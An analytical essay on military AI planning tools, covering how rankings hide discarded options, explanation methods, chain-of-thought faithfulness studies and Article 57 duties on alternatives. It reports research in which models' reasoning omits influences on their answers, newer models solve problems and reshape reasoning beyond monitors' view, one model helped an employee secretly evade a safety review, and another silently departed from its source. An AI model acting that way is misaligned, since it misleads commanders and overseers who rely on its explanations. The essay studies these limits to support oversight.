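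Time pressure rules out some measures. Talbert accepts that safeguards have to relax in missile defence, where seconds matter, and would keep the delays for deliberate strikes. Commanders can learn in training what the model includes, and the program can check the weights instantly, but the Swedish program could need several minutes to answer a "why not" question that requires a new search. When there is less time, it could search only the plans it has already scored, and the screen should make that limit clear.

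Disclosure can also create false confidence. A commander who reads that the software generated 20,000 plans may assume that it missed nothing. *AI Watchdog* cites evidence that explanations can make people more likely to accept a recommendation even when it is wrong. The commander's screen should therefore show gaps and doubtful constraints first, and could leave large counts of generated plans to the auditor.

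Secrecy is a harder problem, because a captured tablet listing everything the planner can represent would show an enemy which crossings the force is unlikely to use. A full decision log would be worse. Park and colleagues observe that security rules and commercial secrecy already limit what is public about military planning systems. These are good reasons to keep the details from the public and store the logs at a protected headquarters, but weaker reasons to withhold either from the commander, since a capable enemy may discover the gaps anyway by watching where the force never goes.

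Sometimes the commander isn't cleared to know a constraint, as when another service offers to disable a radar without revealing how. The screen could still show that a restricted rule removed 300 plans and which officer to ask about it.

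## Whether explanations reveal why a model recommended an option

Anyone who has the weights and scores can see why a weighted sum put one plan first. A learned model is harder to explain because the millions or billions of numbers it learns don't correspond to criteria such as speed or safety. Researchers have developed several methods, each of which explains something different about what these models do.

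### Four sources of opacity

Suppose a commander asks why the software ranked armoured vehicles above helicopters, and the staff can't find out. The cause could be any of these:

| Source of opacity | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | A neural network ranked the plans, and nobody can read its reasons from its numbers | Interpretability research |
| Supplier secrecy | The company treats its ranking method as a trade secret | A contract that gives the armed force access |
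| Classification | The ranking used a sensor that the commander isn't cleared to know about | Clearance, or a reviewer who has it |
| Missing records | The software deleted the scores after displaying the list | A decision log |

Interpretability research, the study of how learned models produce their outputs, addresses only the opacity that comes from complexity. A supplier can also keep a simple formula secret, even one with three weights that an engineer with access could read in a minute. These sources of opacity can overlap. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, point out that military systems rely partly on commercial AI models. A contract could give the Pentagon full access to such a model, but even the supplier's engineers can't fully explain it. Classification also limits outside research, so when Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) surveyed types of military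 AI in *Stop Saying "AI"*, they had to infer how the more secret systems probably work.

Even a perfect explanation of the options on the screen doesn't cover the options that were left off. If the software's map doesn't include fords, an accurate explanation of why one bridge plan ranked above another might include protection and speed, but not the possibility of crossing at a ford.

### Explaining one ranked list

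Suppose a learned model scores the evacuation plans out of 100, and gives the armoured vehicles 74 and the helicopters 70.

Feature attribution divides a score among the inputs that produced it. SHAP, a widely used version, is based on a method from game theory. It starts from a baseline. Here the baseline is an imaginary plan with no escort and average protection and speed, which scores 50. SHAP then replaces the baseline's features with the real plan's, one at a time and in every possible order, and averages each feature's effect on the score.

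For the armoured vehicles, adding only the escort raises the score from 50 to 56, adding only the protection raises it to 54, and adding both raises it to 72. The escort therefore adds 6 points if it is added before the protection and 18 if it is added after, an average of 12. The protection adds 4 points if it is added before the escort and 16 if it is added after, an average of 10. Speed adds 2 points in any order. For the helicopters, suppose each feature has the same effect in any order.

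| | Armoured vehicles | Helicopters | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Escort | +12 | +12 | 0 |
| Protection | +10 | −2 | +12 |
| Speed | +2 | +10 | −8 |
| Score | 74 | 70 | +4 |

The first two columns of numbers are attributions, which show how the model used its inputs but not whether an escort would make the civilians safer. They also depend on the baseline. If the imaginary plan already had an escort, the armoured vehicles' score would break down into a baseline of 56, 16 for protection and 2 for speed, with nothing for the escort.

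The last column is a contrastive explanation, which accounts for the gap between two options and is closer to what the commander asked. The escort contributes the most to the armoured vehicles' score but nothing to their lead, which comes from protection.

A counterfactual test changes an input and runs the model again. Without the escort, the armoured vehicles fall to 56 and the helicopters to 58, so the order reverses. The zero in the escort's row is correct as a difference between averages, but a commander could easily take it to mean that the escort doesn't affect the ranking. This test keeps the plans and changes a fact, whereas a user making a "why not" query asks the planner for a different plan. The test shows what the model does when that fact changes, but only if someone thinks to change it.

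Attribution also has practical problems. An exact SHAP calculation with 20 inputs covers more than a million combinations of inputs, so software usually approximates it. LIME, another common method, fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around one case. In *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance*, Srivastava and Feigh (2024) warn that a small change in the inputs can drastically change the explanations from either method, and consider both unsuitable for high-stakes, real-time decisions.

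Counterfactual tests also work on language models, but the tester has to repeat each version of the prompt because the answers vary. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built an AI agent that finds odd behaviour in a model and edits the prompt to discover the cause. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function that generates random numbers in 26 of 30 answers. The agent traced the mistake to the names of the function's inputs. When it changed them from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in one answer out of 30.

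In another case, a model helped an employee secretly get around a safety review, and the agent traced this to an instruction to be "direct, honest, and bold". A similar instruction in a headquarters' planning software might change its recommendations in ways nobody intended. Each investigation costs about $1 to $2, so an armed force could afford thousands of them before deploying a system.

### What written reasoning leaves out

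Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text reads like an explanation, and a commander may reasonably want to treat it as one. The explanation is faithful if it describes what caused the answer.

Researchers can't observe every cause of a model's answer, so they usually add one themselves. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours answer C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. A military version might add a note that the general prefers the bridge.

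In 2025, Anthropic researchers found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 models whose developers let anyone download them. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the answer in the hint, and its reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and the kind of hint also mattered:

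| What the hint said | Cases in which the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer before | 35.5% |
| An expert believes this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's data tags list this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without permission | 79.4% |

The models acknowledged social pressure least often. This is a concern for military staffs, whose software may well have a record of what the commander prefers.

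The exact percentages are less reliable than the pattern. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost double the earlier one, probably because his hints were more explicit and his scoring was more lenient. Two scoring methods gave 82.6% and 69.7% for the same answers. Young also ran each question only once with each hint and once without, so some answers may have switched by chance. In those cases, faithful reasoning wouldn't credit the hint, because it had no effect.

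The final answers were much less informative than the reasoning before them. In a rougher count based on keywords, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts referred to the hint, but only 28.6% of the answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, 93% of the reasoning texts and none of the answers did. A planning tool that shows the commander only the model's final justification could therefore hide an influence that is plain in its reasoning.

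Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that these tests confuse an unfaithful explanation with an incomplete one. Any short text leaves out some causes. They took cases in which the reasoning didn't mention the hint and applied other tests. In one, they replaced the reasoning with three dots to see whether the answer changed. It often did, in up to 60% of cases for one small model, so the reasoning had influenced the answer in those cases.

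In another test, the model received the original question without the hint, together with the reasoning it had written after seeing the hint. This made the hinted answer more likely, which shows that the reasoning had carried some of the hint's influence without mentioning it. Asking the same question repeatedly also helped reveal the hint's influence in some cases. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts mentioned it was close to 90% for one small model, but below 50% for two others. Extra attempts made little difference for these small models when the hint was in data tags or was a pattern of black squares.

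Zaman and Srivastava used a weak AI judge, which found only 31% of the mentions that people found. But their conclusions held when they repeated two of their tests on texts that contained none of the hint's words. Their distinction between incomplete and false explanations is sound, and it's a good reason not to dismiss all written reasoning. For a commander, though, an incomplete explanation can be as misleading as a false one. If the general's preference led the model to write three paragraphs on the merits of the bridge, those paragraphs may have shaped the ranking, but a reader still wouldn't learn about the preference.

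Readers also struggle to tell which parts of the reasoning mattered. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) restarted small models 50 times from each step of their solutions to maths problems and measured how each step changed the chance of reaching the same final answer. In one solution, two similar-looking steps expressed doubt about earlier work, but one had no effect on the chance and the other raised it from about 52% to 94%. Capable AI judges that read the text found the important steps better than a simple baseline did, but fell well short of what was possible.

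Du and colleagues also found that when a model was allowed to think at length, the share of its solutions that were likely to be correct from the first step rose from 24% to 61%. They take this to mean that the model had effectively solved more of the problems before it began to write. That conclusion seems too strong, because each restart from the first step let the model write out its reasoning again. A model that always needs 100 steps to reach the answer, and always succeeds, would also count as likely to be correct from the start.

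A faithful explanation accurately shows why a model recommended an option, but the option may still be a mistake. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) reports no consistent link between how faithful a model's reasoning was and whether its answer was correct.

### Newer models need to write less

Written reasoning is most trustworthy when the model can't do the task without it, because the text must then contain some of the work the task requires. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), who included researchers from several leading AI companies, called such reasoning a useful but possibly fragile opportunity for oversight. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability in its *Technical primer* (2026) as how far people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

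In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) at AISI report that many of the properties monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than they expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix) reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can solve, without writing down any working, maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. A model with this ability might compare three evacuation plans without writing down any of the comparison, and any reasons it did write might have played no part in the choice.

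Newer models are also better at changing their written reasoning on request. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that GPT-6 Astra did this in 60.9% of tests with medium-length reasoning, against 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This result measures an ability and doesn't show that the model disguises its reasoning without being asked.

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki (2026) and other OpenAI researchers examined what makes models easier or harder to monitor through their written reasoning. Models that predict text better, and some newer designs, can do more without writing out their reasoning. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, can make it better at controlling what it writes. The researchers call both abilities imperfect measures of monitorability, but expect such monitoring to become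 harder as models become more intelligent.

Explaining a ranking is in some ways harder than monitoring. A monitor might only need to catch one sentence in which an agent plans to exceed its orders, but a commander who wants to know why the model ranked the armoured vehicles above the helicopters needs the reasoning to include whatever decided the order.

### Reading the model's internal activations

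Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the lists of numbers a neural network computes as it processes text. Several tools translate these into words. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into features with labels such as "vehicle" or "danger". A natural-language autoencoder produces a text description of the activations. An activation oracle is a second model trained to answer questions about them.

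Karvonen and colleagues tested whether these three tools help explain a model's behaviour. An AI agent read a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, then predicted whether the change would alter the model's behaviour. Some agents could also use one of the tools up to five times. None of the tools improved the predictions for either of the two models examined, and this was true of agents that ran on models from each of three AI companies. The same kinds of tools had clearly helped in earlier studies, in which researchers trained a hidden quirk into a model and asked others to find it.

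The tools usually detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they almost never linked the two. When changing the prompt did alter the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output stated the cause explicitly in only 0.6% of cases. In the evacuation example, such a tool might show that the model was representing the escort while it ranked the plans, but not that the escort caused the model to rank the armoured vehicles first. The agents in the test could only read activations. Changing an activation and observing the result would give stronger evidence of a cause, but Karvonen and colleagues excluded this because it is close to running the experiment that the agents had to predict.

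Activations may be more useful for flagging a doubtful explanation than for supplying the right one. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) reports systematic differences between the activations behind faithful and unfaithful reasoning. However, *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) finds that metric-based detection fails where the model's answer is wrong, which is when a commander most needs it. Good test data is also scarce. The activation study had only 221 human-labelled examples of unfaithful reasoning from the two models whose internals it examined. To get more, its researchers told models to justify answers supplied to them, and the resulting examples may differ from unfaithful reasoning that arises in normal use.

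### Classified, fine-tuned and multi-agent systems

These results come from public models answering exam questions, maths problems and ordinary requests, so they apply only partly to military systems. They are good evidence that written reasoning can omit a decisive cause of the model's answer, but they don't show how often this happens in a particular military system.

A military supplier will often fine-tune a public model by training it further on specialised material. Young's results suggest that training has a large effect on faithfulness. Two of the models he tested were the same size (32 billion parameters), but one acknowledged hints in 56.3% of cases and the other in 81.0%. Testing the public model's faithfulness is therefore a poor guide to the faithfulness of the fine-tuned version.

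Training can also affect how a model departs from its task. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examines models that must work from a source document they were trained to object to. In 65.1% of the cases, a Claude model wrote that the source was misinformation and then gave an output that didn't follow it. GPT-4o more often departed from the source without mentioning it. DeepSeek-V3 followed the source most faithfully. An intelligence officer who asks for an accurate summary of enemy propaganda could get an altered one, either with reasoning that looks responsible or with no warning.

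Classification makes independent checks harder because outside researchers can't run hint tests on a system they can't use. Cleared staff can run the same tests without access to the model's internals, by adding a hint to a prompt and comparing the answers.

Omissions can accumulate in a system with several agents. Suppose five agents work in sequence, and each one's reasoning mentions the deciding factor 70% of the time. If the omissions are independent, all five explanations will be complete only about 17% of the time (0.7^5).

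### Do explanations help people reject bad advice?

Even a faithful explanation is useful only if it improves the decision. Srivastava and Feigh tested this with 180 online participants, who each played a spacecraft commander deciding whether to land a probe on Mars. Participants made a first decision from six charts of a planned trajectory, then a final one after seeing the AI's recommendation. The AI was right 60% of the time and failed in particular weather conditions.

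Some participants got no further help, while others got a one-sentence explanation of the recommendation, context about the task, or both. The context was three screens about the probe's position, the atmosphere and the expected angle of entry. About 70% of final decisions were correct without further help, compared with about 80% with an explanation, context or both. The differences between those three kinds of help weren't statistically significant.

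Even with help, participants ended up agreeing with roughly 40% of the AI's wrong recommendations. Those who got only the explanation were slightly more likely to switch to the AI's view than those who got context. The article reports extremely strong evidence that switching differed among the four groups, but its test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.02, which is much weaker evidence.

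Conditions in the experiment also favored both kinds of help more than conditions in a headquarters would. The AI failed in certain weather, and the context included the weather. When the AI was wrong, its explanation cited charts that were ambiguous or contradicted the recommendation, so an attentive participant could spot the weakness. A language model might instead write a fluent and persuasive case for a bad plan. In addition, the groups with no help and with only context came from earlier experiments, so Srivastava and Feigh didn't randomly assign people to all four groups at the same time.

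Still, showing context is promising because it doesn't require access to the model. In an earlier study, *Exploring the role of judgement and shared situation awareness*, people who saw the information behind an AI's suggestions were less likely to rely on it when they shouldn't have, and they could identify the situations in which it failed. For the evacuation, this would mean showing the commander the bridge report, the weather and the helicopter count before the ranking.

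Explanations can also make people more likely to accept wrong advice. In the meal experiment, the explanation appeared together with the AI's suggestion, so its separate effect is unknown. But it didn't protect people from the AI's mistakes.

Explanations seem to help most when they make errors easy to check for, as in the five experiments on effort mentioned earlier. A commander can check the statement "The armoured vehicles rank first only if the escort arrives by 19:00" by calling the escort, but "Protection contributed 10 points" gives the commander nothing to verify. A counterfactual test produces checkable statements more naturally than an attribution does.

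### Testing a system instead of explaining it

Some people argue that armed forces should worry less about explanations and more about whether a system works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it relieved pain, because they could see that it did. Simpson similarly argues that commanders should judge a surprising plan by the system's record. This view is fairly strong because written reasoning often omits the real cause, and a plausible explanation can easily persuade people to accept a mistake. If a system's top plan succeeds in 900 of 1,000 realistic tests, its success rate in such conditions is very likely between 88% and 92%, whether or not anyone can explain it.

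The missions in which a commander most needs help may be rare. Suppose one mission in 200 involves a river crossing in fog against an enemy who uses decoys. A random set of 1,000 test missions will contain about five of these. If the system succeeds in all five, its true failure rate in such crossings could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 1%, testers would need about 300 such crossings without a failure, which would take around 60,000 random missions.

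Testers can instead build 300 foggy crossings in a simulator. This is much cheaper, but it covers only the rare situations that somebody has thought of, and the results depend on how well the simulator represents them. The enemy can also change tactics after the tests. Like an explanation, a test of success rates can fail to reveal options the system missed. If every test mission uses a map that leaves out the fords, the system may do well on the bridges and nobody will notice that it missed the fords.

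Explanations don't automatically fill this gap, since an explanation method that is reliable in common situations may also fail in rare ones. Counterfactual tests are the most promising way to combine the two approaches. Testers can change a detail that shouldn't matter, such as a unit's name, the order of the reports or a note about the general's preference, and see whether the ranking changes. They can do this without knowing which plan is best or having records of past foggy crossings. If renaming a battalion moves the helicopters into first place, the ranking is unreliable in that situation. The top plan could still be bad even if no such change affects the ranking.

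## What the law requires a commander to know about alternatives

The main treaty rules on attacks, which date from 1977, require an attacker to compare one possible attack with another. They do not mention software or ranked lists, but the comparison is hard when a recommender system does not show some of the possible attacks.

### Article 57

The rules are in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It begins with a duty to take constant care, in all military operations, to spare civilians and civilian objects such as homes. Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, argues that this duty has legal force of its own and covers troop movements as well as attacks. It would therefore apply to the brigade at the river before any attack began.

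For attacks, the article adds more specific duties:

- Verification. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, meaning one the law allows them to attack.
- Means and methods. They must take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and tactics, so as to avoid or at least minimise incidental harm to civilians.
- Proportionality. They must not launch an attack if they should expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.
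- Choice of objective. When several military objectives offer a similar military advantage, the attacker must choose the one that is likely to endanger civilians least. This rule is Article 57(3).

The duty on means and methods covers much of what a planning tool can vary, including the timing and direction of an attack. Quéguiner gives an example of each. The Allies bombed factories in occupied Europe while the workers were away. In the 1991 Gulf War, commanders advised pilots to attack city bridges lengthwise, so that bombs that missed would fall in the river and not on houses.

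### Which states the rules bind

By June 2025, 175 states had ratified the protocol, according to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States, Iran and Pakistan had signed but not ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey had not signed it. These states are still bound by customary law, the general practices that states accept as legally binding.

The duties on verification and on means and methods are part of customary law, according to Just Security, an online forum on national security law. The United States accepts a duty to verify, and in 2023 the Department of Defense added a section to its Law of War Manual on feasible precautions for verifying targets.

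Article 57(3) is more contested. The ICRC considers it customary law, and Just Security's *The Defense Department Stands Alone on Target Selection* lists seven countries whose military manuals recognise it, including Australia, France and the United Kingdom. The ICRC found only one apparent exception in state practice, a 1991 statement by the US Army that the rule was optional. The Pentagon's 2015 manual repeated that position. The Just Security article calls this inexplicable because the same manual required commanders to choose the less harmful of two equally good weapons.

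In December 2016 the Pentagon revised the manual to state that commanders "shall" choose the objective least dangerous to civilians, "provided that all other factors are equal". Just Security's *The Updated DoD Law of War Manual* reports that a defence official called this a clarification, not a change in the department's view of the law. The revision kept the position that Article 57(3) is not necessarily customary law. American commanders therefore have a rule similar to Article 57(3), but it applies in fewer situations, because two targets may offer a similar advantage without being equal in every other respect.

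### A railway with a safer target

Suppose a commander wants to stop enemy trains for two days, and any of these attacks would do it:

| Attack | Expected civilian deaths |
|---|---|
| Station at noon, with a large bomb | 12 |
| Station at 3 a.m., with a smaller bomb | 3 |
| Railway line in open country | 0 |

Enemy troops use the station, so it is a military objective. Suppose also that 12 deaths would not be excessive for the advantage gained. The noon attack then passes the tests of verification and proportionality, which apply to one attack at a time.

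The other two duties are about alternatives. If the night attack is feasible, the duty on means and methods rules out the noon attack. If the commander could choose to attack the line instead, Article 57(3) rules out both attacks on the station. A commander who sees only the noon attack can check every fact on the screen and still approve an attack that would be unlawful for a commander who saw the whole table.

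The way the software scores options can also obscure the comparison that the law requires. Suppose it gives military effect a weight of 0.5, economy 0.4 and civilian safety 0.1, and scores two of the attacks like this:

| Attack | Effect | Economy | Civilian safety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Station at noon | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| Railway line | 0.88 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.74 |

The line scores lower on economy because it needs a second aircraft. A commander who sees only the totals might conclude that the line offers a much smaller military advantage, although its effect is almost the same.

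Lawyers could disagree about whether the second aircraft matters legally. Under the American wording, the need for another sortie means other factors aren't equal, so the rule may not apply. Just Security's article on the revised manual suggests that even a party to the protocol could reach that conclusion. But a lawyer can argue the point only if the screen separately shows each option's effect, the resources it requires and the danger to civilians.

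### Was the discarded option "feasible" or "possible"?

Suppose the software had data on the railway line but left it out of the options it showed. In *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, Wolf (2025) writes that "feasible" usually means practically possible, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. He considers a precaution feasible if its benefit to civilians outweighs its military disadvantage. Asking the software for ten options instead of three might take a minute. That delay would matter little before a strike planned for tomorrow, but it could matter a lot when the target is about to drive away.

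Article 57(3) applies "when a choice is possible". This phrase may require only that aircraft could have hit the line, or it may also require that the commander knew, or should have known, about the line.

The usual standard for judging commanders supports the second meaning. A court should consider what a reasonable commander, acting in good faith, would have concluded from the information reasonably available at the time, without using facts that emerged afterwards. Commanders also do not need to be certain. The Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* quotes the American manual as accepting that, under certain conditions, people may attack despite some doubt about a target. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, reject a single fixed threshold of certainty for attacks.

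However, a commander must also look for information. Quéguiner writes that attackers must systematically use the most effective means reasonably available to get reliable information, and must look for more when in doubt. Wolf quotes a passage, which he attributes to the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, that requires commanders to set up an effective system for gathering intelligence on potential targets. Although these statements concern verification, it seems natural to extend them to alternatives, since nobody can choose the least dangerous target without knowing something about the others.

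On that reading, much depends on why the option was missing. If the software scored the railway line but left it off a short display, the information was in the armed force's own computer and could have been obtained on request, so it was probably "reasonably available" if there was time to ask. If the software never generated the option, its availability depends on whether ordinary staff work would have found it. Staff could find a railway line on any map, but they might never think of a particular combination of aircraft, bomb and angle of attack.

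Quéguiner argues that states have no duty to buy the most precise weapons, but must use any precision weapons they have when it is practical. Similarly, an armed force might have no duty to buy software that displays alternatives, but if its software already has that function, a commander with time to spare should probably use it. An armed force with better software would then have to meet a higher standard.

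This could tempt an armed force to have its software delete rejected options, so that nobody could be blamed for ignoring them. But a commander who deliberately avoided the information would find it hard to claim good faith.

Just Security's article on the revised manual raises the practical objection that any duty of this kind could leave commanders facing "endless operational alternatives" and the threat of prosecution for missing one. Under the earlier American view, a staff that had confirmed the station was a lawful target did not have to study the line.

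That objection was stronger when people had to work out every alternative by hand. Software can work them out in seconds, but people still have to verify each new target, which is still slow. A reasonable limit might be to examine two or three very different options rather than every variation.

A commander may also learn of a safer option after approving an attack. Article 57 requires the attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if the target turns out not to be military or the expected civilian harm turns out to be excessive. In 1999, for example, NATO planners began to doubt that a convoy they were bombing in Yugoslavia was military. They sent a slower aircraft to look and called off the attack after finding civilian vehicles among the military ones. The cancellation rule does not mention safer alternatives. But a commander who can still change the plan is still deciding on the attack,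 so the duty to take feasible precautions presumably continues.

### How much the commander must understand

The legal scholar Taylor Woodcock has examined how "choice architecture", the way options are presented to a decision-maker, affects judgments of proportionality. Like Talbert's triage trap, the idea describes the problem well but doesn't by itself establish a breach of the law, which also allows commanders to rely on options that their staffs have narrowed. A legal problem arises when a reasonable commander would have realised that the list was too narrow and had time to ask for more options.

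Other critics object to turning legal judgments into numbers. They point to the US military's former cut-off values for expected civilian deaths, above which a more senior officer had to approve the strike. The values were not legal limits, but the critics argue that they made a certain number of deaths seem acceptable. The Pentagon had dropped them from its doctrine by 2018. With a cut-off of 15, the noon attack on the station would have needed no higher approval, even though an attack on the line would have killed nobody.

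The criticism is convincing for proportionality, because no formula can determine how many deaths are excessive for stopping the trains for two days. It is less convincing for the choice between alternatives. The estimates of 12, 3 and 0 may be wrong, but without estimates of some kind the commander would have little basis for preferring the line. Some of the same critics argue that attackers should consider proportionality only after they have taken every feasible precaution, which would make the search for alternatives an early step in planning.

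Wolf looks for precautions that don't depend on the person using the system. He divides target verification into stages, from deciding which kinds of people or objects are lawful targets to locating a particular one, and argues that the duty to verify applies at every stage. The duty therefore also covers the choice of software and of the features the software uses to recognise targets. He finds most of these stages in existing NATO and US targeting procedures.

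In one of Wolf's invented examples, the software flags only people who match a profile completely. Of those it flags, 99% are real targets, but it misses half of all the real targets. A looser filter finds more of them but also flags more civilians by mistake. Wolf treats missed targets as a military disadvantage. When a commander is choosing between objectives, missing a target can also lead to civilian deaths, because it may be the one that the attacker could have struck without endangering civilians.

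The ICRC asks that users be able to understand and challenge a system's outputs. The contrary view is that a commander needs only a functional understanding of the software, which means knowing what it does, how reliable it is in given conditions and which procedure to follow, but not how it works inside. Quéguiner's account of responsibility partly supports this view. He does not expect planners to know a target personally, and they may rely on intelligence from others. They are responsible if they have reliable intelligence and still decide wrongly through incompetence, negligence or bad faith.

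The functional view seems right that commanders need not understand a model's internals, since even its developers can't fully explain them. But functional understanding has to include what the software does not look for. A commander who knows that the tool lists only stations can ask for a map. Knowing that 95% of the listed targets are valid would not alert the commander to what the list omits. *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* (2025) similarly argues that decision-makers comply better with the law if they understand crucial elements of how intelligence analysts work.

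Some lawyers go further and argue that Article 57 prescribes an analysis without requiring a human to do it, and that machines might one day do it better. This argument has some force for alternatives, since software can compare far more options than a staff can. Whether this improves compliance depends on what the software includes in its score. The Swedish placement program's score ignores civilians, so comparing more options would not help it identify the plan that is safest for them.

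### The rules in December 2026

The main US policy on military autonomy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* traces to 2012. Garamone (2023) reports in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that the directive requires commanders and operators who authorise or use autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to act with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war.

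According to Rosen and Anderson-Samways, the directive does not cover software that recommends targets or ranks courses of action. It would therefore apply to a missile that selects its own target but not to a program that recommends the same target to an officer. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive contains no specific testing protocols for AI.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates the order to 5 June, so the update was due by 3 September. An August copy of the Department of War's official list, *DoW Issuances*, still showed the January 2023 version, and no new version seems to have been announced since.

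CSIS argues that the update should treat software that selects targets as part of a weapon system. That could bring targeting tools like Maven's under the directive, but a program that plans a brigade's river crossing might remain outside it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for tighter definitions within the existing framework.

The White House memorandum also calls for reliable and controllable AI systems, standard testing methods and training in the limitations of AI. Its public text does not mention rejected options or ranking criteria. The sentence that keeps commanders accountable refers to obligations on matters such as free speech, surveillance and privacy, not specifically to Article 57. The Department of War (2026) had already made Agent Network one of seven priority projects in its AI strategy, with a scope "from campaign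 planning to kill chain execution".

Section 1533 of the defence authorisation act for the 2026 fiscal year provides for a Pentagon team to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models, according to Rosen and Anderson-Samways. Congress had not finished the 2027 bill by mid-November. *Defense Readout* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, reported that the House had passed its version in July but the Senate had not taken up its own since a failed procedural vote that month. Committee staff were negotiating a compromise, and both versions will expire if Congress does not finish by 3 January.

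Weapons reviews might also cover planning software. Article 36 of the protocol requires states to check whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be illegal in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party to the protocol but reviews weapons under its own policy. Whether planning software counts as a means or method of warfare is unsettled. In 2020, the legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska argued for reviewing decision-support systems. Reviewers could check whether a tool's ranking takes danger to civilians into account, but they would do so before the software received the data and settings for a particular mission.

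UN debate has concentrated on autonomous weapons, and states have no agreed definition even of those, according to the Congressional Research Service. Decision support has no comparable forum. The UN General Assembly has adopted resolutions on military AI more broadly, but they do not bind states.

None of these public rules expressly requires a system to show a commander the options it discarded or its ranking criteria. Article 57 regulates what attackers do, so at most it indirectly requires them to get this information when they need it and can reasonably obtain it. Classified rules and contracts may require more.

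### What the IAPS memo proposes

In their memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, Rosen and Anderson-Samways say they want the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to decision support. One named person in the chain of command would be accountable for each engagement in which AI generates targets or recommends lethal force. Operators would carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage of the targeting cycle. The system would keep logs and record its reasoning in readable form, and lawyers would have to review the software as a means or method of warfare.

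The memo also proposes more research on reliability and security, including tests in realistic simulations under time pressure. Suppliers would have to provide faithful reasoning and disclose where nobody can interpret their systems. Operators, commanders and technical staff would receive training in how the systems fail.

These measures would close much of the gap in policy, but they focus on the system's outputs. Even a careful review of every listed target would not reveal the railway line if it was not on the list. The demand for faithful reasoning may also be hard to meet, because models' explanations often leave out what influenced their outputs. The logs would be more useful if they also had to include the candidates the system rejected.

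An example in the memo shows how a commander can narrow the options and still know what was excluded. A target is about to move, so an analyst asks for strike options that use only the aircraft already nearby. The software shows that the available bomb has a larger blast radius and gives a new estimate of civilian harm. The commander and a military lawyer, who know that the analyst excluded other aircraft and why, can then weigh that harm against the chance that the target will escape.

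### Who answers for an option nobody saw

Quéguiner writes that a decision to attack involves as many levels of liability as there are links in the chain. Intelligence services, for example, are responsible if they provide unreliable information. No court seems to have decided a case about an option that software left out, but his approach suggests how responsibility might fall if the commander bombed the station:

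| Why the railway line was missing | What a reasonable commander could have known | Who would probably answer |
|---|---|---|
| It came fourth, and the screen showed three | That the list was short and a request would extend it | The commander, if there was time to ask |
| The score gave civilian safety very little weight | The weights, if the screen or training disclosed them | Whoever approved the weights |
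| A database wrongly listed the line as already destroyed | Little, unless other reports contradicted the entry | The staff responsible for the database |
| The software could target only stations | That the line existed, because any map shows it | The commander and planners, and whoever supplied the software without a warning |

A commander who makes a mistake may be disciplined or dismissed rather than prosecuted. The statute of the International Criminal Court does not make a breach of Article 57(3) a crime in itself. It does criminalize launching an attack knowing that civilian harm will be clearly excessive, but the attack on the station in this example was proportionate. The state can still be responsible for a breach of Article 57 even if no one goes to prison.

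It is also possible that nobody broke the law. If the commander, the planners and the database staff all acted reasonably, each may have taken every feasible precaution, even though civilians died in an attack that a better list could have prevented. Wolf's approach would partly close this gap, because it applies the duty to take precautions when an armed force chooses its software. A force that never tested whether its targeting tool found safer targets could have failed in that duty months before the strike.

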